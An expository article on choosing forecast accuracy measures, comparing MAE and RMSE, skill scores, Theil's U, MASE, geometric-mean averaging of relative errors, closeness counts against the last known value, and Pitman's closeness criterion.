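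The modern argument started in climate research. In *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE) over the root mean square error (RMSE)*, Willmott and Matsuura (2005) called RMSE an inappropriate measure of average error because it depends on the average size of the errors, how much their sizes vary, and the square root of the number of errors. They considered MAE the natural and unambiguous measure. To illustrate this, they invented sets of four errors that all had an MAE of 2.0 but had RMSEs ranging from 2.0 to 4.0. Those are the lowest and highest RMSEs possible for four errors with that MAE, and would result from four errors of 2 and from one error of 8 with three of 0.

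Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, replied that this shows only that RMSE and MAE are different quantities. MAE also varies among sets of errors with the same RMSE. For instance, misses of 4, 4, 4 and 4 have the same RMSE as misses of 8, 0, 0 and 0, but twice the MAE. They recommended using several measures and did not argue that RMSE was superior.

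An anonymous referee recommended rejecting their paper. In an *Interactive comment* (2014) on the journal's website, the referee objected that nobody can interpret an RMSE without knowing how much of it comes from the average size of the errors and how much from variation in their size, and that anyone who knows both has no use for the RMSE. The second point is correct, but any two of MAE, RMSE and the variance of the absolute errors determine the third, so readers who are given the MAE and RMSE can calculate the variation.

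Willmott and Matsuura have a good case for MAE if the reader wants to know the size of an average miss, which is what it measures. With Scott Robeson, they went further in the magazine Eos in 2017, arguing that RMSE "erratically" overestimates average error and that climate models may therefore be more accurate than reported. Switching to MAE would lower the reported errors of both the model and the last-value benchmark. Whether the switch makes the model look better or worse against the benchmark depends on which has the more uneven misses.

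The point about the number of errors is weaker. A larger *n* raises the upper limit on RMSE, but RMSE does not generally rise with it. Duplicating the data changes neither RMSE nor MAE. In Chai and Draxler's simulations with normal errors, RMSE was about 1.00 with either a hundred or a million errors, although the upper limit grew a hundredfold. The *Eos* article argues more reasonably that a larger area or a longer period is likely to include more outliers, which is another reason to compare forecasts on the same events.

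The two sides also disagreed about the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. Willmott and colleagues had objected that squared errors break this rule. If A to B is 2, B to C is 3 and A to C is 4, the distances obey the rule but their squares don't, because 16 is more than 4 + 9. Chai and Draxler proved that RMSE obeys it, since RMSE takes the square root. The referee answered that the objection had been about the individual squared errors. Both statements are true, but neither helps in choosing a measure for forecasts.

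Chai and Draxler's own arguments for RMSE also vary in strength. They point out that absolute values are awkward in calculations that need a gradient, which matters for fitting a model but not for scoring finished forecasts. They also argue that RMSE is usually better at revealing differences between models, because it gives more weight to large errors. It often does produce larger differences, but these can come from very few events. In the zigzag example, *Error measures* changes a single demand figure from 10 to 20, which the constant forecast misses by 9 and the zigzag forecast by 10.5. The zigzag forecast is still nearer on the other nine occasions and still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8. But its RMSE goes from half that of the constant forecast to 12% higher, because the constant forecast is 1.5 units nearer to the changed figure.

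Their main argument is that RMSE suits normally distributed errors, which they consider common. The RMSE of unbiased normal errors estimates their standard deviation, which is enough to describe the whole distribution. The referee replied that MAE does this equally well once multiplied by 1.25. That is nearly right, but in large samples the estimate from MAE needs about 14% more events to be equally precise. The 2017 conference abstract calls MAE the more robust choice because it varies less from sample to sample. But MAE is also a smaller number, and relative to its size it varies about 7% more than RMSE when the errors are normal.

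RMSE loses this advantage to MAE if just two errors in a thousand come from a normal distribution three times as wide as the rest. Ronald Fisher showed in 1920 that squared errors were best in theory for normal errors, but he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute errors often worked better in practice, because real observations usually include some outliers. Chai and Draxler also hint at this problem when they mention earlier work by Chai on satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide, in which RMSE was 1.63 to 2.29 times MAE, far above the ratio of 1.25 for normal errors.

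Neither measure is stable when there are few events. Chai and Draxler drew five sets of four errors from a distribution with a true RMSE of 1, and got RMSEs from 0.65 to 1.48. With sets of ten errors, the range was 0.81 to 1.10. (One of the sets of four is listed with an RMSE of 1.02 and an MAE of 1.16. RMSE can't be smaller than MAE, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.) They sensibly advise people with only four or ten errors to list each error, which takes one line.

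### Choosing by the shape of the errors

Chai and Draxler's second referee, in another *Interactive comment* (2014), was surprised that anyone still found the choice between MAE and RMSE debatable. The referee wrote that MAE is for Laplace errors and RMSE is for normal errors, and that people have long known this. Hodson's *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* (2022) explains the reasoning and traces the debate back to the eighteenth century.

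Hodson's argument uses *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data if a given model is correct. Under a normal distribution, the probability of an error *e* is proportional to exp(−*e*²/2*σ*²). If the errors are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the exponents add and the likelihood depends on the sum of the squared errors. The model with the lowest RMSE therefore has the highest likelihood. Under a Laplace distribution, the probability is proportional to exp(−|*e*|/*b*), where *b* sets the width, so the model with the lowest MAE has the highest likelihood. Hodson concludes that neither measure is inherently better. If the errors fit neither distribution, the evaluator can transform the data, for example by taking logarithms of river flows, or build a likelihood that fits.

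Hodson's rule is a sound way to choose between versions of a model whose errors all have a similar shape. It is less helpful for comparing a model with the last value, because their errors may have different shapes. When both distributions are fitted to a set of errors, the normal fits better if RMSE is less than about 1.32 times MAE, and the Laplace fits better above that. In the eight-event example, the Laplace distribution makes the model's errors about three times as probable as the normal does, while the normal makes the last value's errors five times as probable as the Laplace does. The rule would therefore choose MAE for the model and RMSE for the last value.

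For such cases, Hodson recommends comparing the full likelihoods, using for each forecast the distribution that suits its errors. The outcomes are then about twice as probable under the last value as under the model. This is very weak evidence, and eight errors are too few to establish the shape of a distribution.

Hodson is also wary of routinely reporting both measures, because it leaves readers to decide which one matters. That is a fair complaint about papers that print both without comment. But the gap between the two measures is informative, and in a comparison with the last known value it may be the first sign that a single event decided the result.

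### The cost of large misses

Likelihood helps to find the model that best explains the data, but a person who has to act on a forecast also needs to know how much harm each miss will do. Gneiting's framework starts from that harm, treating the score as the monetary or social loss from a wrong forecast. RMSE implies that a miss of 8 points does 64 times as much harm as a miss of 1, while MAE implies that it does 8 times as much. People often defend RMSE by saying that large errors are especially harmful, which may be true but is a much less specific claim than the one RMSE implies.

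In many cases, the harm from a miss grows faster than its size but more slowly than its square. Suppose the harm is proportional to the size of the miss raised to some power, where 1 corresponds to MAE and 2 to RMSE. In the eight-event example, the model's misses do less total harm than the last value's up to a power of about 1.3, and more beyond that. The last value is therefore the better choice if doubling a miss makes it more than about two and a half times as harmful. That seems likely for a power company that can cover small shortfalls from reserves but would have to cut people off after a large one. For a trader who gains or loses a fixed amount per point, doubling a miss only doubles the harm, so the model is the better choice.

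Sometimes the harm from an error instead stops growing past a certain size. If a miss of 3 points is enough to lose a customer, a miss of 8 is no worse. Counting every miss above 3 points as 3 gives the model a total of 11 and the last value a total of 18, a much bigger lead for the model than on MAE. To justify RMSE, the user therefore has to say how much more large errors matter, and up to what size, not just that they matter.

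Both measures also treat forecasts that are too high and too low as equally bad, which is often unrealistic. Suppose the builder hires workers to match the revenue forecast, and that having too few workers for $1 million of work costs four times as much as having idle workers for $1 million of work. If the idle workers cost 1 per $1 million, the average cost is 16 for a forecast of 0, 12 for a forecast of 4, and 6 for a forecast of 10. This reverses their order on MAE, and the forecast of 10, which costs the least, has the highest RMSE. With costs in this proportion, the best forecast is the 80th percentile of the possible outcomes, because 4/(4 + 1) is 80%.

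A lower error may also have no practical value. *Error measures* describes a manufacturer that would make the same production plan from two forecasts of different accuracy because of limits elsewhere in the business. It recommends simulating the decisions each forecast would lead to and comparing the results. This is usually difficult, but even a simplified simulation can show whether the large errors are the expensive ones.

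## Expressing the errors relative to the last value

Like the relative RMSE, the *relative MAE* is the model's error divided by the last value's error on the same events, so a ratio below 1 means the model's error is smaller. In the eight-event example, the relative MAE is 2.00/2.25 = 0.89 and the relative RMSE is 3.04/2.40 = 1.27.

Ratios have no units, so errors for an index in points can be compared with errors for a temperature in degrees. They don't help to rank models on a single series, because every model's MAE is divided by the same number and the order stays the same whatever the benchmark, as Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*. The benchmark only determines which models fall below 1, and how low a model's ratio can get depends on how the series moves.

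### Skill scores

A *skill score* is 1 minus the ratio, usually given as a percentage:

Skill score = 1 − (error of the model / error of the benchmark)

A perfect forecast scores 100%, a tie scores 0, and the score has no lower limit. The model in the eight-event example has a skill of 11% on MAE and −27% on RMSE.

Many skill scores use the mean squared error without taking the root. The model's score is then 1 − 74/46, or −61%. This looks much worse than −27% but describes the same errors. If *r* is the relative RMSE, the two scores are 1 − *r* and 1 − *r*², and

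1 − *r*² = (1 − *r*)(1 + *r*)

When *r* is close to 1, the second factor is close to 2, so the squared version makes a small gain look almost twice as large. A 5% cut in RMSE becomes a skill of 9.75%. For the nine days of temperatures in the first section, the forecaster's skill is about 49% on RMSE and 74% on mean squared error. The better forecast is always the same under both versions, but "10% skill" could mean either a 10% or a 5% cut in RMSE if a paper doesn't name the error measure.

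### Two formulas called Theil's U

Economists often call the relative RMSE *Theil's U*, after the econometrician Henri Theil. Unfortunately, Theil published two measures under that symbol, one in 1958 and one in 1966, as Signorell notes in *Theil's U Index of Inequality*, the documentation for a function in the programming language R. People now call them U1 and U2:

U1 = RMSE of the model / (√average of *y*² + √average of *f*²)

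U2 = √[ sum of (*y* − *f*)² / sum of (*y* − *v*)² ]

U2 is the relative RMSE, which is 1.27 in the eight-event example. Some textbooks first divide each error by the last value, which gives 1.25 here. U1 is 0.028 for the model and 0.022 for the last value. Both U1 values are close to zero only because the index is above 50 and the errors are a few points. Someone who mistook the model's 0.028 for U2 would think the model's error was 97% smaller than the last value's, when it was 27% larger.

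Theil left open whether U1 should use the values themselves or their changes, and using changes creates a worse problem. The last-value forecast always predicts a change of zero, so its U1 is always 1, the worst possible score. The model's U1 is 0.56, so it appears much better than the last-value forecast despite its higher RMSE.

Signorell recommends U2 because U1 has serious disadvantages. The Economics Network, which supports economics teaching in British universities, warns that textbooks and software do not always mention that there are two versions. A quick check is to score the last-value forecast itself. U2 for this forecast must be 1, so any other result means the software is calculating a different measure.

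### The mean absolute scaled error

Hyndman and Koehler proposed another ratio in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, the *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE). Its denominator comes from the training data, the earlier readings used to fit the model:

MASE = MAE of the model on the test events / MAE of the last-value forecast on the training data

The training data usually contain many changes, so the denominator is zero only if every training reading is the same. This makes it possible to score even a single forecast, whereas relative MAE gives no usable score for a single forecast if the last value is exactly right.

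The drawback is that the numerator and denominator come from different periods. Suppose the training readings are 20, 26, 21, 28 and 22, and the next four outcomes are 24, 23, 25 and 24. A model misses each outcome by 3 points.

| | MAE on test events | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Last value | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The last value missed by an average of 6 points in training, so the model's MASE is 3/6 = 0.50. Yet the model's errors on the test events were twice as large as the last value's. Its MASE is low because the series changed less in the test period than in training. If the series had become more volatile instead, a model could have a MASE well above 1 and still beat the last value on every event.

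Lago and colleagues describe the same problem with electricity prices, which sometimes spike. MASE is lower when the spikes fall in the training data than when they fall in the test period. They also object that models trained on different stretches of data get different denominators, so two models with identical forecasts could have different scores. An evaluator can avoid the second problem by using one training period for every denominator, but Lago and colleagues prefer relative MAE, which avoids both.

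The forecast horizon also matters, because MASE usually divides by the last value's error one period ahead. On a random walk that stays as volatile as before, the last value's errors grow with the square root of the horizon, so its MASE four periods ahead is about 2. A model with a MASE of 1.8 at that horizon would then have a mean absolute error 10% lower than the last value's.

Even so, people often take a MASE below 1 to mean that the forecast beat the benchmark. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) states this as a general rule. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) correctly explains that a benchmark's own MASE compares its new errors with its historical ones.

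The rule fails in a case from Islam and Mohammed (2026), *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*. They forecast monthly spending by 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace, using a seasonal forecast as the benchmark. They write that a score below 1 beats the benchmark, but the benchmark's own average MASE was 1.235. Ten other methods, scored on the same data, had averages between 1 and 1.235, so they did better than the seasonal forecast on this measure, but the rule would count them as worse.

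Reporting the benchmark's MASE next to the model's fixes this. On a single series, dividing the model's MASE by the benchmark's cancels the training error and gives the relative MAE. In the small example above, the relative MAE is 0.50/0.25 = 2.

### Dividing event by event

Another approach is to calculate a ratio for each event and average the ratios. For the eight-event example, the ratios are 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 8, 1/3 and 2. Their mean is 1.54, whereas the relative MAE is 0.89. Most of the mean comes from event 6, where the model missed by 8 and the last value by 1.

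If the last value had missed event 6 by 0.1 points and the model had still missed by 8, that event's ratio would be 80 instead of 8. If the last value is exactly right, the ratio is infinite, or undefined if the model is exactly right too. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* notes that such ratios have an undefined mean and infinite variance. Their average may therefore never converge as events are added, because the next near-perfect last value can produce a ratio large enough to outweigh all the previous ones.

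Leaving out the events with a zero denominator biases the result in the model's favor, because the model could not have beaten the last value on those events. Suppose the outcome of event 8 had been 55, equal to the last value. The absolute errors would then total 17 for both forecasts, giving a relative MAE of 1. Without event 8, the totals would be 14 for the model and 17 for the last value, so the model would appear to be 18% better.

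Adding up the errors before dividing keeps a single calm day, when the benchmark was nearly right, from dominating the average. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026), a test of forecasts for European electricity markets, uses this method.

*A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) defends the MASE for a related reason. The Diebold–Mariano test, the standard test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, divides the average difference between their errors by an estimate of that average's uncertainty. In large samples the result follows a normal distribution, but only if the errors have a finite mean and variance. This condition still holds when all the errors are divided by one constant, as in the MASE, but not when each is divided by the last value's error on that event.

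Franses simulated two equally good models 10,000 times, with 1,000 forecasts from each model every time. The test behaved as it should for squared, absolute and scaled errors but not for event-by-event ratios. This is a good argument against those ratios but a weak one for preferring the MASE to plain absolute error, because on one series the scaling constant cancels out of the test and the result is the same for both.

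### Averaging ratios across series

Evaluators who test a model on many series usually want one overall score, but averaging the relative MAEs can make either forecast look worse, depending on which forecast's errors are the divisor. Suppose the model's relative MAE is 0.5 on one series and 2 on another. The average is 1.25, so the model appears to be 25% worse than the last value. Dividing the last value's errors by the model's instead gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so the last value now appears to be 25% worse.

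Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, show that the MASE favours the benchmark when averaged across series. The average is an arithmetic mean of the ratios of the forecast's error to the benchmark's, weighted by the number of forecasts. A forecast with half the benchmark's error on a series lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.5, while one with twice the error raises it from 1 to 2, so the worse forecast moves the average more. Series with a very small benchmark error can also produce huge ratios, especially if they are short.

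Their remedy is the geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product. Here it is √(0.5 × 2) = 1, whichever forecast is the denominator. Davydenko and Fildes (2016) set out the calculation in *Forecast Error Measures*. For each series *i*, calculate the relative MAE *rᵢ* on the test events, take its logarithm, and multiply by the number of events *nᵢ*. Add up the results for all *m* series, divide by the total number of events, and reverse the logarithm:

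Average relative MAE = exp[ (*n*₁ ln *r*₁ + … + *n*ₘ ln *r*ₘ) / (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₘ) ]

They tested this on 412 products from a maker of household and personal care goods, where experts had adjusted 4,779 monthly sales forecasts produced by software. With the software's forecasts as the benchmark, the average relative MAE was 0.90, so the adjustments reduced the error by 10%. It was 0.96 for upward adjustments and 0.71 for downward ones. The MASE fell by only 6% overall, from 0.96 to 0.90, and did not change for upward adjustments. The mean percentage error rose from 48% to 57%, mostly because some products had very low sales in some months, which made ordinary errors very large in percentage terms.

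In one *EnergyBench* comparison, the winning model depends on the type of average. The table compares a linear regression that used weather forecasts with Timestral, a pretrained model from Mistral AI that ran without them. The benchmark is the value at the same time a week earlier.

| Relative MAE | Price | Wind | Solar | Demand | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 1.51 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
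| Timestral | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Timestral has the lower arithmetic mean and the regression has the lower geometric mean. If the benchmark is instead the previous day's value, which forecasts demand less accurately than the original benchmark (partly because Monday is unlike Sunday) but the other three more accurately, the arithmetic means become about 0.54 for the regression and 0.64 for Timestral. Their order reverses, although neither model's forecasts have changed. The geometric means become 0.51 and 0.60, in the same order as before. (These figures are approximate because the forecasts did not all cover the same days.) A new benchmark multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so it can't change the ranking.

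Despite that consistency, the geometric mean isn't right for every purpose. Suppose the two series with ratios of 0.5 and 2 are both in dollars, and the last value misses by an average of $10 on each. The model then misses by an average of $5 on one and $20 on the other. Switching to the model raises the total from $20 to $25, so for someone who pays for every dollar of error, 1.25 is the correct answer and the geometric mean of 1 doesn't reflect the loss. When errors are in the same unit and matter equally, it is better to add up each forecast's errors across series and divide the model's total by the last value's. The geometric mean is more useful when the units differ or nobody can say how much each series matters.

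It also needs several events per series. With only one event per series, it is the geometric mean of the ratios for individual events, which gives little weight to large misses. In the eight-event example, that mean is 0.69, which makes the model look far better than its relative MAE of 0.89 does. Davydenko and Fildes found that this bias becomes negligible with more than about five events per series.

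A ratio of zero is also a problem, because one series with perfect forecasts makes the whole geometric mean zero. *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of forecasting tasks for comparing models, therefore raises any ratio below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowers any above 100 to 100. It reports 1 minus the geometric mean as a skill score, as does *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which uses the last value as its benchmark. When a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, *fev-bench* gives it the benchmark's error, a ratio of 1, so a model that would have done worse than the benchmark on that task gets a better score by not finishing.

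## Counting which forecast landed nearer

A closeness count needs no cap on extreme values, because each event adds either one or zero to it, however large the errors are. If the model in the eight-event example had missed event 6 by 800 points instead of 8, it would still have been nearer on six of the eight events. A data-entry mistake therefore can't dominate the count, but a forecast that was far worse than the last value also counts the same as one that was slightly worse.

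### The midpoint rule

Let *m* be the point halfway between the model's forecast *f* and the last value *v*. For an outcome *y*, the difference between the two squared errors is

(*y* − *v*)² − (*y* − *f*)² = 2(*f* − *v*)(*y* − *m*)

The model is nearer exactly when *f* − *v* and *y* − *m* have the same sign, meaning that the outcome falls on the model's side of the midpoint. Absolute and squared errors always agree on which forecast is nearer, as DelSole and Tippett note in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks* (2016), so the count is the same with either.

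The model's forecast is nearer than the last known value if the value moves in the predicted direction by more than half the predicted amount. If the model predicts a rise of 2 points, its forecast is nearer whether the value rises by 1.5 points or by 50.

In the eight-event example, the model predicted the right direction seven times, but its forecast was nearer the outcome than the last known value only six times. On event 8 it forecast a rise from 55 to 58, so the index had to end above 56.5 for the forecast to be nearer, and it ended at 56.

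Beating the last value is therefore harder for a model that predicts large changes than for one that predicts small ones, and a useless model does not always win half the time. Suppose the series is a random walk with normally distributed changes. A model that departs from the last value by a tiny amount in a random direction wins about half the time. The momentum forecast, which assumes that the latest change will repeat, wins only 35% of the time. It predicts the right direction half the time, but in many of those cases it predicts more than twice the actual change.

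### Winning by barely moving

As the predicted change shrinks towards zero, the midpoint between the forecast and the last value approaches the last value, and the count depends only on whether the forecast got the direction right. A forecaster who cares only about the count can therefore raise it by predicting very small changes.

Suppose the change in a series is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If a model predicts a change of *d* > 0, its forecast is nearer than the last known value when the actual change is more than *d*/2. The model's mean squared error is 4 + (1 − *d*)².

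| Predicted change | Nearer than the last value | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (last value) | – | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 68% | 4.81 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 4.25 |
| 1 | 60% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 5.00 |

Forecasting a change of 1 gives the lowest MAE and RMSE, but this forecast is nearer than the last value less often than a forecast change of 0.1, which hardly improves on the last value by either measure. As the forecast change *d* approaches zero, the percentage of times it is nearer rises towards 69%, the chance that the series goes up.

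Comparing the two forecasts directly reverses their ranking. The forecast of 1 is nearer the outcome than the forecast of 0.1 whenever the change is above 0.55, which happens 59% of the time. The model with the higher count against the last value is therefore not necessarily the one that is usually nearer the outcome.

The same trade-off applies to models whose predictions vary from event to event. Suppose the actual changes average zero, the predicted and actual changes are jointly normal, and the model makes the best use of what it knows. If *r* is its relative RMSE, its chance of being nearer than the last value on an event is

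1/2 + arctan[ √(1 − *r*²) / 2*r* ] / π

A timid version of the model, which predicts the same directions but almost no movement, wins whenever the direction is right. Its chance is

1/2 + arcsin[ √(1 − *r*²) ] / π

| Relative RMSE of the full forecast | Full forecast nearer | Timid version nearer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 58% | 64% |
| 0.80 | 61% | 70% |
| 0.50 | 73% | 83% |

The timid version always has a relative RMSE of almost 1, so a forecast that is nearer than the last known value 60% of the time could cut RMSE by nearly 20% or by almost nothing.

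In the eight-event example, keeping only a hundredth of each predicted change would raise the count from six to seven, because the smaller predicted change for event 8 no longer overshoots. But the MAE would be 2.24, compared with 2.25 for the last value.

Moving part of the way can also be a legitimate adjustment. Halving the model's predicted changes also gives a count of seven, leaves its MAE at 2.00 and lowers its RMSE from 3.04 to 2.26, below the last value's 2.40. An evaluator who found this in past events would have good reason to try halving on new ones. These eight events can't show that it works, because the halving was chosen after seeing their outcomes.

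Game theorists have studied this problem as a guessing contest. In *Toetjes na*, Ferguson and Genest analyse a game in which children take turns guessing a parent's secret number, and the child with the nearest guess wins the last piece of cake. With two children, the second does best by guessing right next to the first, on the side where the number is more likely to be. If the number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the first child guesses 0.4, a second guess of 0.41 wins 59.5% of the time. A guess of 0.401 does slightly better, and no guess is best because the second child can always move closer to 0.4.

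The first child can prevent this by guessing the median, which gives the second child at most an even chance of being nearer, whichever side they choose. Ferguson and Genest trace the result to the economist Harold Hotelling, who used it in 1929 to explain where two competing vendors would set up along a street. The last value is like a first guess that is fixed and known in advance, whether or not it is near the median.

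The second guesser's advantage is larger when both players have private information. Steele and Zidek (1980), in *Optimal Strategies for Second Guessers*, derived the best rules for such contests. Suppose two people independently judge the weight of an object, and both are equally accurate and equally likely to be too high or too low. If the second person gave their own estimate, each would win half the time. Ferguson and Genest report that the second person wins 75% of the time by hearing the first guess and moving it very slightly towards their own estimate.

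The second guesser's strategy fails only if both estimates are on the same side of the true weight and the second is further away. The estimates fall on the same side half the time, and in half of those cases the second is further away, so the strategy fails a quarter of the time. *Success probabilities for second guessers* (1980) extends the result to guessing an object's location in several dimensions, where the success rate is at least 75% if the guesses are spread symmetrically around the object. *Limit theorems for out guesses with mean-guided second guessing* (1982) also finds an "enormous advantage" for a second guesser who only says whether each target is smaller or larger than the first guess.

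The second person's announced guesses are almost the same as the first person's, so the two people's errors are almost the same too. Someone who saw only the tally of wins would think the second person was a much better judge of weight.

An evaluator can identify forecasts that stay close to the last value by checking the average size of the predicted changes. On any event, the model's absolute error can be lower than the last value's by at most the distance between the two forecasts. If the predicted changes average 0.1 points in size, the model's MAE is at most 0.1 points lower than the last value's, however many events it wins. The evaluator can also set a minimum margin in advance and count only wins larger than that, as long as the same margin applies to losses.

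### Ties and unchanged values

The two forecasts tie if the model predicts no change or if the outcome is exactly midway between them. If the model's forecast for event 8 had been 57, both forecasts would have missed by 1.

When the outcome is unchanged, the last value is exactly right, so it is nearer than the model's forecast unless the model also predicted no change. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* points out that many real series repeat the same value, so unchanged outcomes are common.

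In an invented example, a central bank leaves its interest rate unchanged at eight meetings and changes it by 0.25 points at two others. At the eight meetings, a model's forecast is 0.02 points away from the current rate. At the other two, it predicts a change of 0.20 points in the right direction. The model's forecast is nearer than the last value at only two of the ten meetings, but its MAE is 0.026, about half the last value's 0.050.

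If the bank always moves in quarter points, rounding the model's forecasts to the nearest quarter is reasonable, and it makes all ten exactly right. The model then wins two events and ties on eight, so its score depends on how ties are counted. The table also includes the nine days of temperatures from the first section, with six wins, one loss and two ties.

| Treatment of ties | Interest rate | Temperatures |
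|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2 of 2 (100%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Count half for each forecast | 6 of 10 (60%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Give them to the last value | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Give them to the model | 10 of 10 (100%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |

DelSole and Tippett recommend dropping ties, although their own data had none. This suits the sign test, which compares the remaining wins and losses with tosses of a fair coin, but it can hide how few events the result depends on. For example, the figure of 100% leaves out the eight meetings at which the two interest-rate forecasts were identical.

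Armstrong and Collopy give the model a point only if its error is smaller than the last value's, so ties count for the last value. A model that copied the last value every time would score 0%, the same as one that was further away on every event. Counting each tie as half a point would give the copy 50%, which makes more sense for two identical forecasts. It is safest to report the numbers of wins, losses and ties, so that readers can calculate either score.

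Dropping events with unchanged outcomes is harder to justify. In the interest-rate example, before rounding, doing so would remove all eight of the model's losses and leave it with a perfect record. A model could then predict a change at every meeting without penalty for false alarms.

Rounding in the published data produces many of these unchanged values. Suppose an unemployment rate changes each month by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the statistics office publishes it to one decimal place. The published rate will be unchanged in about 37% of months. A model that forecasts to more decimal places will almost never match it exactly, so the last known value will be nearer in almost all of those months. The model's forecast can therefore be nearer in at most about 63% of months, even if it always predicts the direction of the other changes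 correctly. If it predicts direction no better than chance and its predicted changes are tiny, its forecast will be nearer in about 32% of months.

Rounding the forecasts to the same precision as the outcomes removes most of this handicap. It also creates new ties, because small predicted changes round to zero.

Software can miss ties in decimal data. If the last value is 4.1, the model's forecast is 4.3 and the outcome is 4.2, the last value and the forecast both miss by 0.1. But computers usually store decimals as binary approximations, and standard arithmetic makes the model's error slightly smaller, so the software counts the model as nearer. Converting the data to whole numbers of tenths before comparing them avoids the problem.

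### Pitman's closeness criterion

Statisticians have argued for decades over a way of comparing estimates that resembles counting which forecast landed nearer. In 1937, the Australian statistician E. J. G. Pitman proposed that one estimator, meaning a rule for calculating an estimate from data, is closer than another if it is more likely than not to be nearer the true value. Yoo (1993), in *On Pitman domination*, adds that this must hold for every possible true value. A closeness count on past events estimates the same kind of probability, with the outcome in place of the true value.

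Pitman suggested that estimators with equal chances of being too high and too low would do well on this criterion. The midpoint rule shows why the median does well in forecasting. If a rival forecast is above the median, the midpoint between them is too, so the outcome has at least an even chance of being below the midpoint and so nearer the median. The same argument works for a rival below. The median is therefore at least as likely as any rival to be the nearer of the two, and it also minimises the expected absolute error. But some other forecast usually has a better chance of beating a particular rival, such as the last value.

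C. R. Rao revived interest in the criterion around 1980. *Some Comments on the Minimum Mean Square Error as a Criterion* (Rao, 1980) argues that people use squared error mainly because it is simple and mathematically convenient. Carl Friedrich Gauss, who introduced it, had readily agreed that the choice was arbitrary. Rao objected that squaring overemphasizes large errors that may seldom occur, so an estimator can have a low mean squared error without usually being near the truth.

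One of Rao's examples is estimating the variance of a normal distribution. With eight observations, the usual estimate adds up the squared deviations from their average and divides by 7. Dividing by 9 instead lowers the RMSE by 12%, but the result is nearer the true variance than the usual estimate only 34% of the time.

The usual estimate of the variance is most often somewhat too low and occasionally much too high. Dividing by 9 shrinks every estimate, which makes the low ones slightly worse and the very high ones much better. A formula in Yatracos (2011), *Pitman's Closeness Criterion and Shrinkage Estimates of the Variance and the S.D*, implies that the usual estimate is nearer whenever it is less than 1.125 times the true variance. This is the midpoint rule applied to two estimates in a fixed proportion.

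Rao accepted squared error as a way of deriving estimators, but thought that people should then judge them by criteria such as nearness. Jerome Keating, Robert Mason and Pranab Sen developed the theory in their book *Pitman's Measure of Closeness* (1993), which presents the measure as an alternative to the traditional criteria and includes a correction for ties.

The main criticism came the same year in *Is Pitman Closeness a Reasonable Criterion* (Robert, Hwang and Strawderman, 1993), which concluded that statisticians should use Pitman closeness "very cautiously, if ever". The paper showed that the criterion can conflict with decision theory, which chooses an estimator by its expected loss. It also objected that the criterion depends on how the errors of the two estimators vary together, and that it can produce cycles in which no estimator is best. Yatracos summarises another objection,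 that the criterion may reflect only slightly more than half of the possible cases. An estimator that is nearer 51% of the time would be preferred no matter how wrong it was the other 49%.

George Casella and Martin Wells hoped in their comment on the paper that use of the criterion would "finally cease", and Robert and colleagues agreed. Rao replied by changing the probabilities in one of their examples so that the estimator with the higher expected loss was almost certain to be nearer, while the other had a one in 10²³ chance. Rao suggested that his critics might still choose the estimator with the lower expected loss, but that "a shrewd businessman" might not. According to Yatracos, they did not answer this point.

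Rao's example is convincing because the probabilities are known, and nobody would plan for an error with a chance of one in 10²³. A forecaster whose forecast was nearer in seven events out of eight knows much less about how often events like the eighth occur, which might be once in ten times or once in a thousand. If the possible loss is large, the count alone is a poor basis for taking the risk.

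Rao would include closeness among his criteria except, perhaps, when the customer has a definite loss function, a rule that assigns a loss to each error. He thought such cases were rare, but a power company that can put a price on its shortfalls should compare those costs and has little use for the count. Yatracos similarly would choose an estimator that is nearer 70% of the time over one with a slightly lower mean squared error, but he wants to see both figures.

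### Cycles between forecasts

The most surprising objection to the criterion concerns comparisons of three or more forecasts. Suppose forecasts A, B and C have these absolute errors on three events:

| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A is nearer than B on events 1 and 2, B is nearer than C on events 1 and 3, and C is nearer than A on events 2 and 3. Each forecast therefore beats one of the others by two events to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so none ranks first. All three have an MAE of 2.00 and an RMSE of 2.16.

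*Nontransitive dice are unsurprising* (2013) describes sets of dice with the same property and connects them to Condorcet's paradox, in which most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Each event in the table corresponds to a voter, with the forecasts ranked from nearest to furthest: A, B, C for event 1; C, A, B for event 2; and B, C, A for event 3. Only the rankings count, so A beats B by being slightly nearer on two events, even though B is nearer by a larger margin on the third.

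More events allow more lopsided results. Suppose A's errors on ten events are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, while B's are 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10, then 1. A is nearer on the first nine events by 1 point each, and B is nearer on the tenth by 9 points. The two forecasts have the same MAE and RMSE because they have the same errors in a different order. This illustrates the warning from Robert and colleagues that the criterion depends on how the errors vary together.

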